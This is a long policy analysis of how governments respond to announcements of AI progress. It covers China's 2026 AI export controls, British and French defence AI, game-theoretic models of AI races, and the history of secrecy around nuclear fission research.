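Beijing also considered restricting the models themselves. Reuters reported in July that the Ministry of Commerce had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. According to Fortune's account of the report, the talks covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones, and whether to treat leaks or theft as national security offences. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, connected the talks to worry about models that could be used for hacking.

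The proposal officials published on 16 October was narrower. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports, alongside others in biotechnology and solar power. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said China would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. The proposal would ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and require a licence to export AI that helps find software vulnerabilities.

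Announcement 48 from China's Ministry of Commerce (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026) requires exporters to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or let a foreign owner take control of it. Exporters must name the recipient and the intended use. The public had until 15 November to comment, but this one requirement took effect at once, and it covers transfers that had begun but were not complete.

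Wallstreetcn's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, which reproduces an article by an account linked to state television, lists some of the thresholds. They include more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than two trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and abilities that rank among the world's top ten. Models trained on data the state considers "core" and certain agents designed mainly for defence or critical infrastructure could not be exported at all.

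The ministry said the controls on AI were needed to guard against attacks on critical infrastructure and defence systems, and to keep AI under human control. These reasons explain the rule on malicious code well, but the top-ten threshold less well, because a model's rank depends on its competitors as well as on how dangerous it is. Such a threshold would let China control its best models, whatever they were, as a government would want to do if it were protecting a technological lead.

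### Why the weights are still public

The draft controls leave large exceptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and that technology already in open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. The spokesperson promised that new open-source releases would receive licences automatically, almost as soon as a company reported them.

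Companies have already used this route. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies had registered under the new system. The account linked to state television adds that they had completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement. *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the weights of a new Z.ai model were available for download that month.

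China benefits from developing AI openly. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid deployment, partly in response to American limits on chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that published weights let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to popular models, which weakens Nvidia's advantage in software.

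A state can release a model's open weights and still restrict travel by the people who built it. Someone who downloads the model gets the finished product, but not the training data, the failed experiments or the builders' judgement.

Even so, Chan's third indicator has moved since February. Companies must now notify the government of a release covered by the list, and once the list is final they will need a licence, even if officials grant it automatically. Officials could later use the same system to make approval harder. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Chinese lab leaders said they were under no pressure to close their models, and Xi again praised open source. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) nonetheless suggests that the commitment to openness may be less durable than the labs believe.

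### Britain and France

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, rather than on bias or free speech. It was also to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute still studies how people might lose control of advanced AI, which overlaps with what Congress asked of the Pentagon's committee. But it is part of the civilian science ministry, and it tests models that companies have built.

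Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended that the armed forces make much greater use of AI and autonomous systems, but it had little to do with building more general AI. The government accepted all its recommendations. The review promised £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027, £400 million a year for a new defence innovation body, and at least 10% of the equipment budget for novel technologies.

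Later spending has followed the same pattern. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership worth up to £750 million over five years with Palantir, the American company behind the Pentagon's Maven system. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million to develop the country's own AI industry, is a civilian programme.

In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that builds general-purpose AI models. The agreement allows the forces to run those models on French infrastructure, which protects military data and reduces dependence on American firms. Mistral still decides what to develop next.

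### Buying, subsidising, restricting and building

| | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | The PLA seeks systems that use commercial models | The Ministry of Defence buys data and targeting software |
| Subsidise | National and local funds support AI companies and research | A civilian fund supports British AI companies |
| Restrict | Some researchers need permission to travel, and exporters must register listed technology | The government can block foreign takeovers of AI companies on security grounds |
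| Build | State institutes do research on AGI, with no visible project on the scale of a frontier lab | No publicly known AGI project |

China differs from Britain most in how far it restricts people and technology. It has extended its controls to employees of private companies, which is unusual for a government that does not officially treat those companies' products as secret. Its spending on AGI research is harder to compare, because China publishes a total for defence but no line-by-line research budget like the Pentagon's. Outsiders also cannot tell which researchers need permission to travel, what the labs share with the PLA, or how good Chinese companies' unreleased models are.

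Chan argues that a government hiding an AGI programme would probably stop executives from talking about AGI in public. This argument is not very convincing, since their talk reveals nothing about what the state is doing and might even help to hide it. Physical evidence would be more reliable. If Beijing took over enough of Alibaba's and Tencent's data centres to train a frontier model, the companies' customers would soon notice that they had less computing power.

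## Why can announcing progress draw a state in?

Governments have often acted soon after a public announcement of AI progress, but where the timing is well documented, officials or their advisers usually had plans under way already. Announcements seem to speed up these plans and make them easier to fund. There is little evidence that an announcement has ever created a state programme from nothing, and some famous announcements led to no visible government action.

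### Four effects of an announcement

An announcement can change what officials believe is possible. Research that might have led nowhere looks like a safer investment once somebody has succeeded, even if they don't publish their method. AI companies react the same way. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

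News can also help officials who already wanted to act. Japan's Fifth Generation launch helped Robert Kahn at DARPA, who had wanted a bigger budget for two years. If officials are using the news this way, we would expect their plans to predate it.

A government that learns of a breakthrough privately may hope to keep it secret, but once newspapers have covered it, officials have to assume that rival governments know about it too and are drawing the same conclusions. Levin and Maas's argument for a pre-emptive sprint depends on this assumption.

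Publicity also makes inaction hard to defend. Officials may have to explain to a legislature why they ignored front-page news, which they might never have to do for a classified memo. This pressure favours visible responses, such as a strategy or a task force, whether or not they are useful.

Officials can also learn from researchers' silence. Levin and Maas counted insiders' behaviour among their signs of a runway, and a sudden silence would be one example. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing in Western journals, and he warned Stalin. Silence is harder to interpret today because frontier labs already withhold much of their work for commercial reasons. It would be a clearer sign if several competing labs stopped publishing on one subject at about the same time.

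### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how knowledge about rivals affects a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

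A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B 1.2.

If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, each sees an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning and its chance of causing a disaster by half a point each. These effects cancel out, so both teams choose full safety. Team A wins by 0.5 to 0.2, and its AI works.

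If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that capability. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A still wins, but with a 25% risk of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, A realises that B could abandon all precautions and score 1.2. To match that score, A has to cut its own safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, which puts the risk of disaster at 70%.

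The same knowledge would reassure A if B were far behind. With B at 0.4, A would lead by 1.1 and could take every precaution without B overtaking it. The risk would fall to zero, compared with 25% if A knew nothing about B.

Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for the same enmity and range:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
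|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% |

Learning about rivals raises the average risk because close races are common and very dangerous. For a government considering its own project, the number of teams matters more. A third team raises the risk in every row, so an announcement that drew another state into the race could do more damage than one that only revealed the existing teams' relative positions. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. The winner is then unlikely to be a weak team that skimped on safety.

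### When information makes a race safer

Whether knowing about rivals increases the danger depends on the assumptions. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the formulas give a 67% risk if two teams know each other's capabilities and a 78% risk if each knows only its own. Teams that care less about losing have less to gain from a risky attempt to catch up.

The result also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this rule, because research involves luck and the weaker state sometimes wins. In its model, states are safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own, except in highly "decisive" races, where a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning. The paper quotes Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing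 for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

Nobody knows how decisive a race to AGI would be. Those who expect an AI to improve itself rapidly would say a lead of a few months could settle the race, which supports the original result. If rivals can copy a breakthrough within a year, as some Chinese researchers expect, announcing progress looks less dangerous.

Other models complicate the case for secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance towards a safety threshold. Hidden capabilities make it harder for those firms to keep to a slower pace. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a state behind in a moderately hostile rivalry does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, so the dangerous news would be that it had caught up.

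Some experimental evidence suggests that relative position matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a game of at least five rounds, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. The result is only suggestive for governments, because they decide through ministries and committees.

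The Armstrong model's larger gap on state funding is that it treats capabilities as fixed. A team can respond to news about a rival only by taking fewer precautions, whereas a real government can also raise its budget. The model can therefore show why an announcement might make a race more dangerous, but not how much a government would spend in response.

### Which disclosures invite nationalisation

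Announcing a result and publishing the method behind it can have opposite effects on a government. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model, argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about what systems can do makes nationalisation more likely, because a government can see when and where to intervene. Openness about science and source code makes it less likely, because the work spreads to many groups in many countries and leaves less for any one government to seize. Such openness may also encourage researchers to resist official control.

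On this reasoning, a lab that wants to stay independent should not both advertise its results and hide its methods, but the American frontier labs do roughly that.

Bostrom adds that publishing algorithms makes computing power more important, since everyone then has the same ideas. This seems to favour governments, which can buy or control computers more easily than they can produce a brilliant insight. But open science also helps small groups. A closed project has to make every discovery itself, so a large team's chances grow faster than its size. If the research is public and only one idea is missing, a team's chances grow roughly in proportion to its size, and a small group may well find the idea first. Which effect is stronger depends on whether hardware or ideas are scarcer. Frontier AI now needs enormous data centres, so the advantage probably lies with states and large companies.

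Bostrom worried mainly that openness would narrow the gap between competitors. If an otherwise finished system needed six more months of work to make it controllable, a developer with a three-month lead could not do that work and stay ahead. He considered a policy of publishing early and closing later, but pointed out that nobody could rely on a lab's promise to share when the lab could so easily withdraw it. Such a switch would also produce the kind of sudden silence that alarms other governments.

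In his earlier book, *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether governments would notice a leading project. He thought intelligence agencies were not looking very hard, presumably because hardly anyone expected superintelligence soon. If prestigious scientists came to think it was close, agencies would probably begin to monitor researchers, and a government could promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress. He also thought governments might fail to do this if a breakthrough came without warning, the subject became disreputable, or companies lobbied to protect a profitable business.

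Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes Bostrom's passage on monitoring and finds it politically naive, because technology companies were already closely tied to national security. Carrigan seems right about these ties. The Pentagon has contracts with four frontier labs and the National Security Agency tests new models, so the US government is unlikely to overlook a leading project. Bostrom also wrote when AI research was hard to monitor because it needed little more than a personal computer. Frontier training now takes data centres that are hard to hide. But the government's awareness of these projects has not led it to nationalise them, even though the heads of several labs say openly that superintelligence may be near.

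### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top player. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Many writers have called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into spending more on research. The evidence for this comparison is thinner than its popularity suggests. According to Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI*, two unnamed professors who had advised China on AI told *The New York Times* that the defeats had played a role in the plan. An article from CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, cites the same two professors for the stronger claim that the games "galvanized"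 Chinese politicians. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) also takes the comparison from the *Times*. It adds that Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke's match, so the authorities evidently found the defeat embarrassing.

Planning had begun before Ke lost. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, had suggested how China should develop a new generation of AI. Wu, Wang and Pan wrote in *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?* (February 2017) that AI had won "unprecedented attention" in China. Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?* quotes a *New York Times* report from the month of Ke's match that China was already preparing a multibillion-dollar programme. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out that Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily well before the government set targets.

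Ke's defeat therefore cannot have started the plan, though it may have helped the plan's supporters. Lee's defeat is a better candidate because it came more than a year earlier. But the White House published its own AI research strategy in October 2016, which gave Chinese officials a reason to respond regardless of the Go matches.

The record is clearer for South Korea. Within days of Lee Sedol's loss to AlphaGo, the government promised about 1 trillion won for AI over five years, and President Park Geun-hye said the "AlphaGo shock" had taught Koreans the importance of AI before it was too late. Much of the country had watched the match, which made it hard for the government to defend doing nothing.

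### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and governments responded the following year. In April 2023, China issued draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text or images), and Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on large models. In August, the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to study how the armed forces should use generative AI. These measures were very likely linked to ChatGPT's release, since they dealt with the same kind of technology.

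US officials were already treating AI as a matter of national security before ChatGPT brought it to public attention. Washington's most consequential restriction of that period, the limits on sales of advanced chips to China, was announced by the Commerce Department on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. Defence funding requests did not surge after the release. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI for fiscal 2024 and the same amount for fiscal 2025.

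The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips, and President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. In April, a House committee called for tighter export controls in a report on DeepSeek, and the administration began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The president's remark and the committee's report connect the release to official concern more directly than anything published about AlphaGo and China's plan.

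There is still a strong rival explanation for the chip controls, because Washington had tightened them repeatedly since 2022, most recently a week before R1 appeared. The administration also reversed its position on the H20 in July 2025, which it is unlikely to have done if DeepSeek had convinced it that China was close to a decisive weapon. Another apparent response, the $500 billion Stargate data centre venture, was a private project that its backers must have planned before Trump presented it on 21 January, and the market panic came later still.

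In the race model, news of R1 was risky because it suggested that the gap between the two countries was small. American politicians who opposed regulating AI could now argue that the United States might lose its lead if it delayed even briefly.

### The results of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The month before, engineers using AI coding agents twice set a new public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, a test of how hard a common form of encryption is to break. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said that many organisations with large fleets of graphics chips could now break 1024-bit keys, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

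No official response can be clearly traced to the publication of either result. The order renaming AI "super intelligence" came in September, before OpenAI posted its manuscripts. Trump announced a task force in October, but its duties are general and give no sign that mathematics prompted it. The results may have added to its urgency, but officials were already so busy with AI that the effect of any one announcement is hard to isolate. A larger research budget would take months to appear.

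### Announcements with little official response

Cases such as AlphaGo are famous partly because governments seemed to respond to them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, but there is no record of a government starting a national AI programme in response. Few people then thought chess software would lead to anything more general.

In February 2019 OpenAI said it would withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. No government stepped in to control the model, and OpenAI published it in full that November. GPT-3, which followed the next year, was a much greater advance, but Levin and Maas found no sign that any state had begun a sprint to AGI. OpenAI offered GPT-3 mainly to programmers, and it became widely known only through later products.

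These examples suggest that governments respond more to progress that the public notices, or that a rival country has made, than to technical progress itself. ChatGPT used a refined version of technology that had been available for two years. R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had announced months earlier, but Washington was surprised that a Chinese company had built it.

### Warnings that also advertise

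Companies have reasons to present their work as vital to national security, since doing so can bring them contracts, help with electricity and land, and a sympathetic hearing on regulation. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a programme to help defenders repair their systems. Ding recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing".

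Altman leads a competitor, and a warning can be both accurate and good for business. But talk of danger gives officials grounds to restrict or take over the company's product. A company that invites such restrictions is more believable than one that only asks for subsidies.

In Ding's model, even an honest warning can speed up a race. A lab that finds a dangerous capability is more likely than others to have made a technical advance, so its warning gives rivals a reason to accelerate. The labs with the most valuable leads have the most to lose from this and therefore keep quiet more often. Because rivals know this, they do not treat every warning as a sign of a breakthrough.

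A government that rewards labs for giving warnings can make this worse. Over much of the model's range, doubling a lab's total benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one provokes a rival, so provoked acceleration quadruples. The average progress of the labs that report stays the same, and an official who looked only at the reports would miss the change. Ding finds voluntary warnings reassuring when there are no outside rewards. If a lab's only benefit from speaking is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will speak only when that protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival.

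In the model, the rival is another lab, but a foreign government could draw the same inference. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence the most powerful weapon ever and expects China to be a serious competitor once it "wakes up to AGI". A widely read essay that makes this case could help convince China's government that AGI is important.

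### Private briefings

Companies and scientists can avoid much of this by speaking to officials in private. A private briefing can include details too dangerous to publish, and it does not alert rivals. Bostrom thought some developers might aim their disclosures at particular audiences for similar reasons. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel to public warnings sharply reduces the chance that each public warning makes a rival speed up.

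Private warnings have also prompted governments to act. In 1939 physicists warned President Roosevelt by letter that an atomic bomb might be possible, although published research on fission had already alarmed scientists in several countries. In December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography after the companies privately told the government about weaknesses in it. That is a stronger reaction than any known response to the mathematics manuscripts. The subject may explain the reaction as well as the private channel, since the agency's own work is protecting and breaking codes.

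Private briefings leave everyone else uninformed. Citizens cannot judge a policy if they don't know what prompted it, and other experts cannot check whether a company has exaggerated. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race is likely to promote secrecy and make robust public debate about the risks harder.

Publicity probably still matters more for funding than for secrecy. An agency can ask a lab to hold back a paper without telling anyone else, but large sums usually need approval from a legislature, whose members have to justify the spending to voters. Robert Cooper, for example, cited Japan's public announcement when he asked Congress to fund Strategic Computing.

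## What did governments do when physicists discovered fission?

The US government first funded nuclear fission research in February 1940, spending $6,000 fourteen months after chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. It did not commit to building a bomb until the second half of 1942, and it then spent about $2 billion. For much of the time in between, physicists tried to keep the research secret with almost no help from officials.

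### Szilárd's attempt to stop publication

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, and they published almost immediately. Splitting one nucleus releases very little energy. To get a useful amount, or an explosion, physicists needed a chain reaction, in which the neutrons from each split nucleus split more than one other nucleus.

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew of a substance that would sustain one. He patented the idea in 1934 and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, suggests in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilárd was really trying to interest the military, since officials had to examine a secret weapons patent closely. The British authorities did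 not fund the work.

Szilárd was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep quiet about it. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the worst. On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning him that a cable might follow with a proposal to withhold results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own work on fission and did not mention secrecy. The French heard nothing more for weeks, and in mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

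Fermi and Szilárd had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilárd and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to delay publication, and he gave way because he was in the minority.

Their friends cabled a plan to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first but delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. The plan was fairly practical in the United States because one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*, handled nearly all important physics papers.

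Joliot-Curie refused to join the agreement in early April. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history of the bomb, attributes his refusal to a single American letter published before everyone had joined. Weart found several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and he doubted that every laboratory would honour a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. He hoped to develop nuclear power, and might not get the money if others published first. He also expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. An inaccurate American press release had also led the French to think that a laboratory in Washington had already announced their result. Szilárd cabled that the Washington work was harmless, but Joliot-Curie still decided to publish.

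### The letters of April 1939

On 22 April the French group published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, and many physicists now took the possibility of a chain reaction seriously. The true figure is about 2.5, which is still enough for a chain reaction.

Some physicists wrote to their governments. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn officials and begin experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists wrote to their Academy of Sciences at about the same time, though Weart is less sure that the French paper prompted them.

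None of these governments already had a fission programme, so the April 1939 paper is a clearer case of publication drawing in a state than any AI announcement since AlphaGo. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study of Szilárd, blames Joliot-Curie's publication for several countries' nuclear weapons programmes. That is probably too strong, because the research that followed was at first modest and concerned nuclear energy, and the idea of a chain reaction was spreading anyway. Ord notes that once Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer knew about fission, each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of the others. If Joliot-Curie had not published, the letters might have been delayed by some months, but somebody would still have written them.

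### From $6,000 to $2 billion

American scientists first asked the army and navy for money and got none, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Szilárd then helped arrange Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, who responded in October 1939 by setting up an advisory committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the government's standards laboratory. On 1 November the committee recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide, which led to the $6,000 payment, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

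The Department of Energy's history gives the later totals according to which body ran the work:

| Start | Body in charge | Money |
|---|---|---|
| October 1939 | Briggs's uranium committee | $6,000 in the first payment |
| June 1940 | National Defense Research Committee, run by civilians | $0.5 million |
| 1941 | Office of Scientific Research and Development, run by civilians | $14.6 million |
| 1942 | The army's Manhattan District | $2.2 billion |

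Ord's total is lower, at $1.83 billion, because he stops counting at the end of August 1945. He calculates that the country spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the programme as in the three years before.

Officials hesitated for so long mainly because nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, published an estimate of 44 tons, far too much for any aircraft to carry. American scientists also wrongly assumed that a bomb would use slow neutrons. A slow-neutron reaction would have heated the uranium and blown it apart before most of it could react.

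In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Britain who had left Germany and Austria, concluded that a bomb using fast neutrons might need a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most readily. The British government set up the MAUD committee to investigate, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, although it would have worked with less than half of that.

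The committee's cost estimate was much less accurate. It estimated that a plant able to produce ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, also guessed too low. He estimated in December 1941 that basic research and pilot plants would cost $4 million or $5 million, and in late 1942 that the whole project would cost $400 million, about a fifth of the final cost. We can't know whether Roosevelt would have approved a $2 billion project in 1941. He never had to decide, because he committed the country one step at a time on estimates that were too low.

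Briggs filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence, a prominent physicist at Berkeley, about the report, and both men pressed for action. Bush removed fission research from Briggs's control in December 1941. In September 1942 the army appointed General Leslie Groves to run the project, which received the highest priority for scarce supplies.

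By 1942 money could buy most of the remaining work, which is close to the change from no to yes that Levin and Maas describe. About two-thirds of the spending went on building plants and other facilities, and only 8% on scientific work. But a technical estimate had sat in a file for months and changed policy only when Oliphant took it to people who could act on it.

Historians disagree about how much the Einstein letter mattered. Ord gives Szilárd and his friends the largest role in getting the government involved. Wellerstein believes that without the letter some other agency would soon have set up a similar committee, and the bomb would have arrived about the same time. Grace likewise found that Briggs's committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. The small sums support Wellerstein's view, but he concedes that the committee may have kept some good scientists on uranium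 who would otherwise have gone to other war work.

### The graphite measurement

Szilárd also wanted Briggs's committee to deal with secrecy. In April 1940 Admiral Harold Bowen, attending as an observer, suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary. By then Szilárd had withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor.

Szilárd's most important success was keeping a finding about graphite, a form of carbon, unpublished. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite would work. Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, had overruled Szilárd a year earlier but now sided with him, and Fermi held the result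 back.

German scientists made their own measurement later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned instead to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. Their main source was a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The Germans never had enough heavy water for a working reactor, so they could not make plutonium, the other material suitable for a bomb. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

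The episode is often offered as evidence that scientific secrecy works. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes an account of it while proposing nuclear law as a precedent for classifying AI research. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans appear not to have noticed. They might have overlooked Fermi's paper too, although his name would have attracted more attention. British scientists also mistakenly rejected graphite until the Americans corrected them, so for a time the secrecy kept an ally uninformed too.

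Another withheld paper probably made less difference. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilárd an article explaining how a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would itself undergo fission. Szilárd persuaded him to delay publication. According to Ord, German scientists worked out the idea for themselves that July.

In June the *Physical Review* published a paper on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. He promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates, so that the physicists who wrote them would not lose credit. Within a few weeks his committee controlled all American publication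 on fission, still without government involvement. Physicists accepted this largely because they feared Germany. France was falling, and Lawrence told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

Civilian agencies and then the army took over this censorship between 1940 and 1943. Wellerstein says that even the military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war.

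### Flerov and the missing papers

Breit's censorship kept foreign scientists from reading American results, but they could still notice that the papers had stopped appearing. The physicist Georgy Flerov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. In 1942, while serving in the Red Army, he looked through recent foreign journals and found nothing about nuclear physics. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon and urged Stalin to resume Soviet research. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

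Flerov's inference was right, but his letter was probably not what persuaded Stalin's government. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's growing interest to intelligence reports on the British and American projects, which began arriving soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. Published science had prompted a similar appeal even earlier, in February 1941. The physicist V. A. Maslov asked for military work on atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, citing recent papers, mostly from abroad.

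None of these warnings led to a crash programme. According to Ord, the Soviet project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. Stalin expanded it enormously only after Hiroshima, when the Americans, by using the bomb, unavoidably proved that one was possible.

On 12 August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, partly to show scientists what they could now discuss and what they still had to keep secret. The first version included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which the by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials cut the sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

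### Born secret

By 1946 American officials were considering sharing nuclear knowledge as a way to control it. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations that year, would have given an international body control of uranium supplies and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw this as an attempt to preserve America's lead and rejected it.

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. It created a category called Restricted Data, covering all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. This information became known as "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists until an official releases it, whereas information is ordinarily open until an official classifies it.

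Unlike ordinary classification, the rule covers information that private citizens produce on their own. The Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) explains that someone who sketched a bomb design on a napkin could in theory have to surrender the napkin. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 to allow a private nuclear industry but kept the rule. Its reach over private citizens is constitutionally doubtful, and the one famous dispute, over a 1979 magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, ended without a final ruling.

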